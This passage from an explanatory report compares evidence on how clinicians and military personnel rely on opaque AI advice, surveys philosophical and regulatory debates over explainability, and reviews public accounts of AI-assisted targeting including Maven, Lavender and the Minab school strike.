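Cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice in 3.9% of all the rounds analysed, including those where the advice was correct, compared with 9.0% for the public. In rounds where the algorithm was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and background in AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for advisers described as well tested (8.5%) as for those described as still being tested (4.6%), and whether the adviser was human or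 an algorithm made little difference.

Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but other differences between the groups may also explain it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI tools became much more common in between. The cadets all came from one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

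Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. There is reason to doubt this. They write that they counted only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis appears to include all the rounds with an algorithm's advice. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and about 44% of rounds came with an algorithm's advice. That makes about 519 rounds, and the analysis includes 516. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, and the analysis includes 1,592.

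So the analysis appears to include nearly every easier round with algorithmic advice, even those in which the algorithm agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who was already right and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. This would not affect the finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but the apparent aversion could be mostly a result of how the rounds were counted.

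### Decisions to shoot or strike

For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 Australian trainee officers in 2024 on decisions to use force. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, playing a gunner who was protecting soldiers on reconnaissance and had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In some clips the person approaching held a weapon, and in others a camera or phone. The researchers added labels like those of object-recognition software to some clips, and made some of the labels wrong.

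The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees decided correctly, even though the trainees made many errors that correct labels could have prevented. In one series of clips, they decided correctly much less often when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle. If the researchers' statistical model had the usual logistic form, its estimates for the clearer footage imply that trainees were right about 29% of the time with a camera and 93% with a rifle.

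Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted what they saw more than the labels, partly because the briefing had warned that labels could be wrong. With 81 participants, the estimates were imprecise, so the labels may still have had a moderate effect in either direction. The trainees could also see the scene themselves and didn't need the labels if they looked carefully, so the experiment doesn't show how gunners would treat a label they couldn't check.

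A larger study more closely resembled the task of approving targets nominated by software. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The team wanted to know whether decision-makers would defer more to AI-generated intelligence than to human analysts, according to its project page, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

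*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes less readily if an AI system, and not a human intelligence officer, had supplied the information, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The study found no evidence of automation bias. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

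Approving more of a system's recommendations is an improvement only if enough of them are correct, but the abstract presents the effect of explanations as an improvement that encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. If the extra details are facts that an officer can compare with other intelligence, they may help him tell good recommendations from bad ones, but if they only make a recommendation sound better supported, he may approve more of the bad ones too. To find out which happens, researchers would have to include recommendations they knew to be wrong, as Jabbour's team did with its biased model, and measure how often explanations led people to reject them.

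The result also doesn't show what happens in an operational unit. Shereshevsky describes it as a single study with clear limits. Journalists have reported that operators in Gaza approved targets within seconds, under conditions that an experiment on individual judgement may not reproduce. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a military sets procedures that have people trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from its commanders' decisions, and individuals could make those errors without any automation bias.

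### Surveys of officers' trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Paul Lushenko (2026) of the US Army War College studied which AI systems officers say they would trust for strategic decision-making. In October 2023, he ran a conjoint experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. This type of experiment describes systems with randomly varied features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects people's answers. The officers' stated trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features.

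*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), published by the Modern War Institute, describes an earlier survey experiment that varied nine attributes of battlefield systems, including how they would be used and with what oversight. It reports that service members doubted the merits of working with such machines in a hypothetical war against a near-peer adversary. But *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) warns that officers may approve technologies they don't trust. Stated distrust is therefore weak evidence that officers would refuse a machine's recommendation, and the surveys did not test whether they could recognise a wrong one.

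### Comparing the medical and military evidence

| Experiment | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians | Partly, from their own reading of the case | Biased predictions lowered accuracy; explanations did not prevent it |
| Brain scans (2026 review) | 35 neurosurgeons | Partly, from their own reading of the scan | Predictions came with higher accuracy; heat maps added nothing significant |
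| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults | Yes in easier rounds, not fully in harder ones | Advice changed 23% of answers |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | Yes, in the rounds analysed for mistakes | Cadets followed wrong advice less often |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Yes, by watching the scene | Labels had no significant effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Only through the intelligence they received | More approval for human sources; extra detail closed the gap |

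The medical participants were practising clinicians working on familiar tasks. Much of the military evidence comes from trainees and the general public, and even the Israeli sample may not represent the officers who approve strikes. The aircraft and shooting tasks had time limits, but no participant in any of these experiments could harm a real patient or kill anyone. Medicine also has evidence from real care, such as the EAGLE trial, in which doctors who knew about the flags left about half of the flagged patients unscanned. No comparable public experiment has studied officers making real targeting decisions.

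Jabbour's clinicians followed bad predictions, while Agarwal's radiologists gave predictions too little weight and the Israeli participants preferred human sources. These results need not conflict, because the same person can rely on a model both too much and too little. Someone who follows a quarter of a model's recommendations, without being able to tell which are right, relies too much on the wrong ones and too little on the right ones. The tasks also differed. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another, and experimental results from one task likewise may not hold for another. A gunner watching a person on a screen can compare the machine's label with what he sees, but an officer approving a target from a database may have nothing to compare it with.

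In Israel, explanations made people more willing to approve strikes, but they did not protect clinicians from biased predictions or significantly improve the neurosurgeons' accuracy. Telling people that an adviser was well tested made them follow it more, which is useful only if it was in fact well tested. The cadets' results suggest that training might help, although people could learn to see the right answer in that task.

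Modern War Institute's *Designing lethal decisions* argues that people who intervene at the last stage are the least reliable means of correcting a system's errors, because they have little time and incomplete information. This is probably right for errors the person cannot see, but a final look can still catch something visible, such as a child walking into the area. The hard rounds of the aircraft task, in which a feature was completely hidden, came closest to testing how people handle an identification they cannot check, but Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their analysis of mistakes.

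## Arguments over whether proven reliability is enough without reasons

If people can't catch a machine's errors because they can't see the signal it uses, the case for using it has to rest on how often it is right. Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether reliability alone can ever be enough.

### The comparison with drugs that nobody understood

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that it can. His argument runs roughly as follows:

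1. Doctors' theories about why treatments work are often incomplete or wrong, so a careful test is better evidence than an explanation.
2. Doctors rightly prescribe some treatments that nobody fully understands, because tests have shown that they work.
3. An opaque model puts doctors in a similar position.
4. Doctors may therefore rely on an opaque model for the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

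Medical history includes both mistaken theories and effective treatments that nobody could explain. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood.

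These cases show that an explanation cannot replace a test, but an explanation may still be useful once a test exists. Because researchers could read a pneumonia model's rule, they discovered that it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. London replies that the rating correctly predicted deaths under usual care, and that doctors should use a model only for the decisions on which it has been tested. That policy would have prevented the harm if someone had noticed that the model had not been tested for choosing whom to send home.

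The philosopher Berman Chan objects to comparing opaque models with lithium. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it works, but she knows why she is giving it to this patient. The patient has unstable moods and resembles the people in the trials, and the doctor can look up how many of them improved. If an opaque model recommends a treatment, she may not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

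Chan has found a real difference, although it is smaller for some models. Doctors who received the mortality alert in Taiwan could in principle have looked up who took part in the trial and how many fewer of them died, just as they could for lithium. They could not find out what in a particular patient's tracing had triggered the alert. This matters because an average benefit can hide a group of patients whom the treatment harms. Researchers studying a drug can look for such groups by age or kidney function, but they have much less idea which groups to compare when a model uses a signal they do not recognise.

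Chan would allow doctors to use an opaque model if they can confirm its result independently, or if the patient is so ill that there is little to lose. The ECG model in the EAGLE trial would qualify, because an ultrasound scan can confirm a weak heart. REDMOD usually would not, because it flags scans on which radiologists see no tumour. Yet those are the scans on which it could help them most.

### Why a model's test results may not last

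A drug trial also stays informative for longer than a test of a model. In their commentary *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data.

A reliable model can start to fail when conditions change, even if the model itself stays the same. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, discuss a model that has learned to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. As the virus mutates, those symptoms may become less common among infected people. Doctors can foresee the problem only if they know that the model uses those symptoms. Drugs can also fail when conditions change, as antibiotics do when bacteria become resistant. But models are vulnerable to some changes that don't affect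 drugs. For example, a new ECG machine can disrupt a model but doesn't change how aspirin works.

Developers often respond to such changes by retraining the model, but evidence that the old version was reliable doesn't prove that the new one is. A drug company that altered a molecule would not expect regulators to accept the old trial as proof that the new one worked. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a doctor who enters the same facts for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better. Two hospitals that retrain their copies of a model on their own patients can also get different diagnoses from the same facts. Hatherley also cites research in which updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with a model until they had learned how the new version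 behaved.

Ratti and Zuchowski defend a weaker form of London's comparison. Because drugs and models are both opaque, researchers have a reason to try testing models with the methods that have managed similar uncertainties in medicine, though the shared opacity does not prove those methods will work. On this reading, the argument supports using opaque models only after they have been tested as rigorously as drugs. London similarly wants developers to test a model on data from varied settings, compare it with usual care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients, and keep checking it afterwards. Few of the models that detect unrecognised signals have met that standard.

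### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more general argument, which does not depend on drugs:

1. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time.
2. People can establish that a model is such a process without following its calculations.
3. A doctor can therefore be justified in believing the result of an opaque model.

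According to a theory called computational reliabilism, people can gather evidence that a process is reliable without seeing inside the model. They can compare its results with known answers and experimental data, check whether a result is only an artefact of how developers built the model, examine its record of successes and failures, and draw on expert judgement.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that a program used to explain an opaque model is itself opaque, so anyone who doubts the model has similar grounds to doubt the explanation. This is a good objection to heat maps, but not to a model simple enough to read directly, because it needs no second program to explain it.

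Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency is not entirely clear. Their article argues that trust does not require transparency but elsewhere calls it "necessary, although not sufficient", as Véliz and colleagues noticed. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma describe their theory as an alternative to transparency.

They don't claim that a doctor who is justified in believing a result is therefore justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable model predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both can accept the prediction and still disagree about what is safest for the baby.

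A claim that a model is reliable enough to believe has to specify both the kind of result and the population. If a hospital used REDMOD on a population in which 1 person in 1,000 had pancreatic cancer, about 81% of its results would be right, because it would correctly clear most of the healthy people. But nearly all of its flags would be false alarms, so a doctor who believed them would usually be wrong. The flags were right much more often in the study's test set, where cancer was far more common.

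In later versions of the theory, a system is reliable over a particular range of cases. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines reliability across the kinds of cases in which people use a system. *Beyond transparency* (2025) favours defining it by what an instrument would usually do over an appropriate range of cases, rather than by its past record alone, though someone still has to decide what range is appropriate.

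Whether a doctor should defer to a model can depend on which patients are used to measure reliability. Taken strictly, Durán and Jongsma's theory implies that a doctor who disagrees with a more reliable model should accept the model's answer. Hatherley points out that a model might be more reliable than doctors across the whole population but less reliable in one community or among patients with a particular disease. There may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

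### Knowing when a model has left its tested population

Véliz and colleagues give an example of how a reliable model can become unreliable. A toxic factory raises the risk of severe cancer in one postal district, and a model correctly learns to give more severe diagnoses to patients who live there when their scans are unclear. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears. The model may then overestimate the severity of local patients' cancers, and some patients may have surgery they don't need.

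If doctors knew that a model used postal district to predict risk because a factory there affected residents' health, they would know to check the model when the factory closed. They would have no such warning if the model relied on a signal that nobody had recognised. A hospital can compare its patients' age, sex and illnesses, and its equipment, with those in the original tests, but the signal may depend on something the hospital doesn't record. When Obermeyer's team applied its Swedish risk threshold to American ECGs, the model flagged a far larger share than it had in Sweden. The researchers discovered this by running the model, because they had no description of the signal from which to predict it.

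In their reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma write that their list of evidence is open and could include a measure of the model's uncertainty. Such a measure might help when a patient is unlike anyone in the training data. It would be much less useful after the factory closed, because the patients and their addresses would look the same as before and only the connection between address and disease would have changed.

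A hospital could discover that change by tracking what happens to patients, unless treatment hides what would have happened without it. Once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can tell whether it would have become dangerous. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials can reveal this kind of overtreatment. This is a reasonable argument, but a trial that ended before the factory closed would not reveal the change either. Trust based on reliability therefore requires repeated testing, and it is hard to say how often when the signal is unknown.

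### Rudin's case for models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a different conclusion from the weakness of post-hoc explanations. In a 2019 paper, she argued that developers should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions and build interpretable ones instead. With help from the summary in Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, her case can be set out like this:

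1. When a mistake could do serious harm, people need to know how a model reaches its results.
2. A post-hoc explanation cannot reliably tell them, because it differs from the model it describes.
3. An interpretable model can often be just as accurate.
4. Developers should therefore use an interpretable model unless they have shown that none can match the opaque one.

Much of the dispute is about whether explainable models must be less accurate. In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military research, described an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability. It said the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable, while easily explained methods such as decision trees were less accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, particularly for data in which each item already has a meaning, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory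 result. She adds that developers who understand a model can find problems in their data and improve the next version. She and Joanna Radin also cite image recognition studies in which making a network more interpretable reduced its accuracy only slightly.

In some medical comparisons, accuracy was lower when the model or its inputs were easier to interpret. Given one woman who would develop breast cancer within a year and one who would not, the opaque model Mirai would assign the higher risk to the wrong woman about 16 times in 100, and the partly interpretable AsymMirai about 21 times. In the 2019 ECG study, the network that used the raw tracing also did better than the model built from 39 named items. The 39-item model was itself too complicated to follow, so a simple formula based on the same items might have done even worse.

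Requiring an interpretable model therefore seems to reduce accuracy most for raw images and signals, where researchers have found most of the unrecognised predictors. A fully interpretable model can use only features that someone has described. The slurred wave in the ECG, measured on its own, predicted sudden death far less well than the full network. Research can reduce this loss by identifying new features, as when pathologists learned to score tumour cells beside fat after a network had drawn attention to them. Someone who agrees with Rudin could still build an opaque model to discover features, then use those features in a model that doctors can read.

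The burden of proof she proposes is also hard to meet literally, because nobody can test every possible interpretable model. A developer can show only that serious attempts fell short. Even this weaker requirement would be useful, because developers who assume that an accurate model must be opaque may never try to build an interpretable one.

### The dispute over a "lethal prejudice"

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model misses more disease or raises more false alarms, and patients are worse off unless something compensates for those errors. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he also writes that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to make diagnoses and predictions, and undervalue statistical methods. A doctor's dislike of an opaque model may therefore come partly from overconfidence.

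Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard object that a model benefits patients only if doctors respond well to its results, and that people are more likely to reject an algorithm when they find it opaque. Suppose an opaque model finds 80 of 100 cases of a disease, but doctors act on only half of its correct flags, so 40 patients get treatment. If an interpretable model finds 70 of those cases and doctors act on 80% of its correct flags, 56 patients get treatment.

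They add that developers have reason to accommodate doctors' preferences, even if those preferences are prejudices, because a model helps no one if doctors don't use it. Accuracy may also matter less for some tasks. They cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas, leaving the pathologists to examine those areas.

The evidence is mixed on whether interpretability changes doctors' behaviour enough to outweigh a loss of accuracy. The doctors in Taiwan responded to an alert that gave no reason, and fewer of their patients died. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps did not protect clinicians from biased predictions. But Hatherley and colleagues' 2025 defence of post-hoc explanations cites a study in which radiologists with heat maps identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately than those with the model's output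 alone. The heat maps also made them more likely to overrule the model when it was wrong.

None of these studies compared an accurate opaque model with a somewhat less accurate one that doctors could understand. Resolving the dispute would require that experiment, with patients' health as the outcome. London objects to preferring simple models without evidence of a compensating benefit, while Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard object to always putting accuracy first. Both positions allow the better choice to vary from one model to another.

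### Whether doctors owe patients reasons

Another argument against opaque models would apply even if they were perfectly accurate. Doctors must give patients the information they need to make their own choices, which includes the reasons for a recommendation. A doctor who relies on an opaque model can't give those reasons, so on this view she fails the patient even when the recommendation is correct.

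Quinn and colleagues emphasise that a patient or another doctor can discuss a reason, question it and perhaps find a mistake in it. A recommendation may also depend on a hidden value judgement, for example if a model favours a chemotherapy that prolongs life but lowers its quality. Chan adds that patients who understand an upsetting diagnosis may be less likely to deny it, and that those who know why they are taking an unpleasant treatment may be more likely to continue it.

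Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors need to explain the options and their consequences, not the algorithm. A model could present several suitable treatments with their risks, and the patient could choose among them. They note that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them. Chan answers that a doctor can see the tumour in an MRI image and knows that it led to her diagnosis, while a risk score gives her nothing comparable to examine.

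How much the lack of reasons matters probably depends on what the doctor proposes to do. A doctor in Taiwan could tell a patient that an ECG model had found a high risk of death, and that closer care after such alerts reduced deaths in a trial. That would be an honest reason for extra monitoring, even though it wouldn't identify what was wrong. If a surgeon proposed removing someone's pancreas because REDMOD had flagged a normal-looking scan, the patient could ask how often such flags were right, but neither the patient nor a second radiologist could examine the finding itself.

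In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

### How medical regulators have answered

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must give recommendations to health professionals and let them independently review the basis for each one, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals.

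The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this rule in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers meet the review condition by describing in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used and how they validated it. Software for urgent decisions generally fails the condition, because a clinician has no time to review the basis for its recommendations. The revision also relaxed the policy on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

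A model that reads ECGs or CT scans cannot use the exemption, however well its developers explain it. It must go through the FDA's device process, which requires evidence that it is safe and effective, but not that doctors can explain each result. The agency has approved EchoNext, although the cardiologist who led the project cannot see what it detects. In effect, American law lets some software avoid FDA review if clinicians can review it themselves, and relies on testing for opaque models that read scans and tracings.

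The European Union's AI Act classes medical AI as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale. Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must provide instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limitations. A person overseeing the system must be able to understand those limitations, guard against relying too much on the system, and disregard or override its output.

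These duties do not clearly require anyone to explain how a network reached a particular result. A radiologist could have full authority to override REDMOD and still be unable to tell which flags to override. The Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for listed uses, which include emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general.

The EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices.

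## What is publicly known about machine recognition in targeting

There appear to be no published studies of the software that armed forces use in targeting comparable to those behind REDMOD or the mortality alert in Taiwan. Outsiders therefore depend on official statements, unnamed insiders and the inferences of journalists and researchers. These accounts conflict in places, partly because people use "AI" for several tasks that have little in common.

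### Four tasks in targeting

Wood and colleagues sort military AI by use, into software that processes intelligence, software that nominates targets, and software inside weapons. They admit that secrecy forced them into some "educated guesswork". A comparison with medicine needs a slightly different division, into recognising objects, inferring a person's status, ranking targets, and striking without further human action.

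Developers train a network to recognise objects, such as tanks in satellite images, by using labelled pictures, as they would for chest X-rays. An analyst who doubts a flag can usually look at the picture and see whether it shows a tank, although camouflage or blur can make this impossible. The task is therefore more like spotting polyps during a colonoscopy than predicting death from a normal-looking ECG.

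Inferring a person's status means estimating from calls, contacts and movements whether they belong to an armed group. The US National Security Agency's SKYNET programme tried this with phone records. Of the four tasks, this is the most similar to medical risk modelling. A photograph can't show membership, so the software combines indirect indicators into a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a person counts as a suspected fighter. A hospital usually learns whether a patient it flagged fell ill, but nobody may ever independently establish what role someone killed as a suspected fighter had.

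Ranking software orders the targets on a list by importance and may match each one with a weapon. The right order depends on what the commander wants to achieve, so it has no ground truth comparable to a diagnosis. If a site is on the list by mistake, the software can move it to the top without anyone rechecking what the site is.

Some weapons can select and strike a target without further human action. Wood and colleagues distinguish weapons that do this throughout an attack from those that do so only at the end, for instance after losing contact with their operator. The nearest medical counterpart is probably the implanted defibrillator, which gives a shock without a doctor's approval. But cardiologists understand the heart rhythms it responds to and can test it on recordings of those rhythms.

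### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find possible militant hideouts in drone footage, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven now does more than recognise objects. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a Palantir conference in March 2026 that it combines radar signals, images and electronic communications into a single picture, identifies the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposes weapons and lines of attack. Stanley has direct knowledge of the system, but he was speaking at the supplier's event.

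In late 2024, Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, became part of the system. Accounts differ on what Claude did in the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as scanning and summarising documents. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) cites unnamed sources who said that tools such as Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the Washington Post in reporting that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

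An officer can compare a summary with the original document, but a nomination drawn from many sources is much harder to check. Officials do not seem to have said publicly how the work was divided between the language model, the image recognition and the older software. The models have also changed. The Pentagon barred Anthropic after the company insisted on limits to military use of Claude, and by May the Pentagon had cleared eight suppliers for its most secret networks. Evidence about Claude's performance in March would not show how well its replacements work.

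Much of the reporting is about the number of targets. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) and Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) add two figures to those in Klare and Lyngaas, but the four figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck in Iran | The White House, in an official count reported by Klare |
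| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets Central Command could attack | Michael Kurilla, its retired commander, quoted by Lyngaas |
| 1,000 a day, rising to 5,000 with language models | Targets the system could process | Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, in GZERO Media |
| 1,000 an hour | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target | Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the agency responsible for Maven's image recognition, in Airwars |

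The official count works out at about 340 strikes a day, well below the claimed capacity. None of the figures measures how many targets were correct. The White House said all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, while the New York Times and other news organisations reported visible destruction of civilian facilities.

### What operators do with the suggestions

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, according to Defense One (2026). These official statements establish who formally decides, but not how closely anyone examines a machine's suggestion.

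Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little visibility into why the software had flagged them. This is a journalist's account of one unnamed soldier, and it sounds like automation bias. But the account does not include how many of the suggestions were wrong, and someone who accepts nearly everything from a very accurate system may be behaving sensibly. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

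No public account of Maven examined here claims that it detects something trained analysts cannot recognise. The targeter's experience is the closest these accounts come to describing an opaque model, but it doesn't show that Maven does this. He may have had no reasons on his screen, or no time to read them, and an analyst with the original image could have seen at once what the software had found.

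### Lavender

The public evidence about machines inferring a person's status comes mainly from Gaza. In an investigation +972 Magazine published in April 2024, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one stage it had identified 37,000 potential targets, according to Airwars. One intelligence source said that he spent 20 seconds on each and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers told +972 that reviewers used the time mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one person working eight hours a day could have reviewed the whole list in 26 days.

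They also said that the military had manually checked a sample of several hundred people and found that Lavender was correct about 90% of the time. If the same rate held for the full list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such affiliation. Gaza had roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, so those 3,700 would be fewer than 1 in 500 of the people who were not fighters. A medical test with that specificity would be excellent, but these errors would have put thousands of people in danger.

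The 90% figure is weak evidence of accuracy. The people who ran the check worked for the organisation that used the system, and they presumably compared its output with the military's own intelligence. If that intelligence wrongly listed a man as a fighter, the check would have counted the error as a success. The figure would also change if commanders lowered the threshold to get more names.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and it described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence sources. If that is accurate, Lavender is not a risk model. Nobody outside the military is known to have examined the system, so the dispute is between the accounts of unnamed officers and the military's denial.

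Even if the officers' account is accurate, Lavender may not have used an unrecognised signal. The indicators +972 mentions include frequent changes of phone or address, which any analyst can interpret. A score that combines many such indicators may be inscrutable, as the ECG model built from 39 named items was, even if it detects nothing new.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (September 2026), draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who attribute the strike to two American Tomahawk missiles. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility when the article was published, and in July President Trump said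 he doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. In March, Volker Türk spoke of "a reported 168" pupils, teachers and others, according to OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026). Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* also gives 168 but adds that the Minab prosecutor later counted 156 dead, including 120 students and 26 teachers. Some reports give 168 as the number of children alone, which the prosecutor's count contradicts. The US government had not confirmed any toll when Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).

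The accounts agree much more about the original mistake, which was that American target data still classed the school building as military. The building had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to satellite analysis by Amnesty International, a wall went up between the school and the rest of the compound at some point from 2013 to 2016 (cited in Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). People briefed on the preliminary investigation told the New York Times that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data (ARY News, 2026, *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack*).

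One American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old imagery. The imagery's age may not be the full explanation, because a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. If the military's imagery was from about 2019 and similarly sharp, someone who examined it closely could probably have seen that the site had changed.

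AI's role is less clear. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the people who compile target lists. They said the compound was probably on a list built up over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Lyngaas wrote in May that it was still unclear whether AI had contributed.

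The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times in September said that the site was entered into Maven with the wrong classification and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said the company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and that the function has already caught some anomalies.

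These accounts are compatible on the main point, that people had entered or kept the wrong information before any software ranked the site. They differ on whether reliance on the software then helped the mistake persist. Klare writes that the school was on an "AI-generated target list", but the September account describes a site that was already misclassified when it entered Maven. None of the accounts claims that image recognition misidentified the school as a base. Albergotti reports that reviewers who noticed something odd could have requested a computer comparison of old and new images, and that it is unclear whether anyone did. Based on what has been established so far, the closest medical parallel is a program that puts a patient at the top of the surgery list because his chart contains a wrong diagnosis.

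Defense One infers from the strike that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. Haste probably contributed to the strike. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that, before the attack on Iran, work on target lists that once took hours took several minutes. But the wrong entry had gone uncorrected for years before the war, when there was no rush, so more time would have helped only if someone had used it to check the site.

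Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one on the team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error. Target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target, is optional, and it is not publicly known whether Central Command vetted the Minab site.

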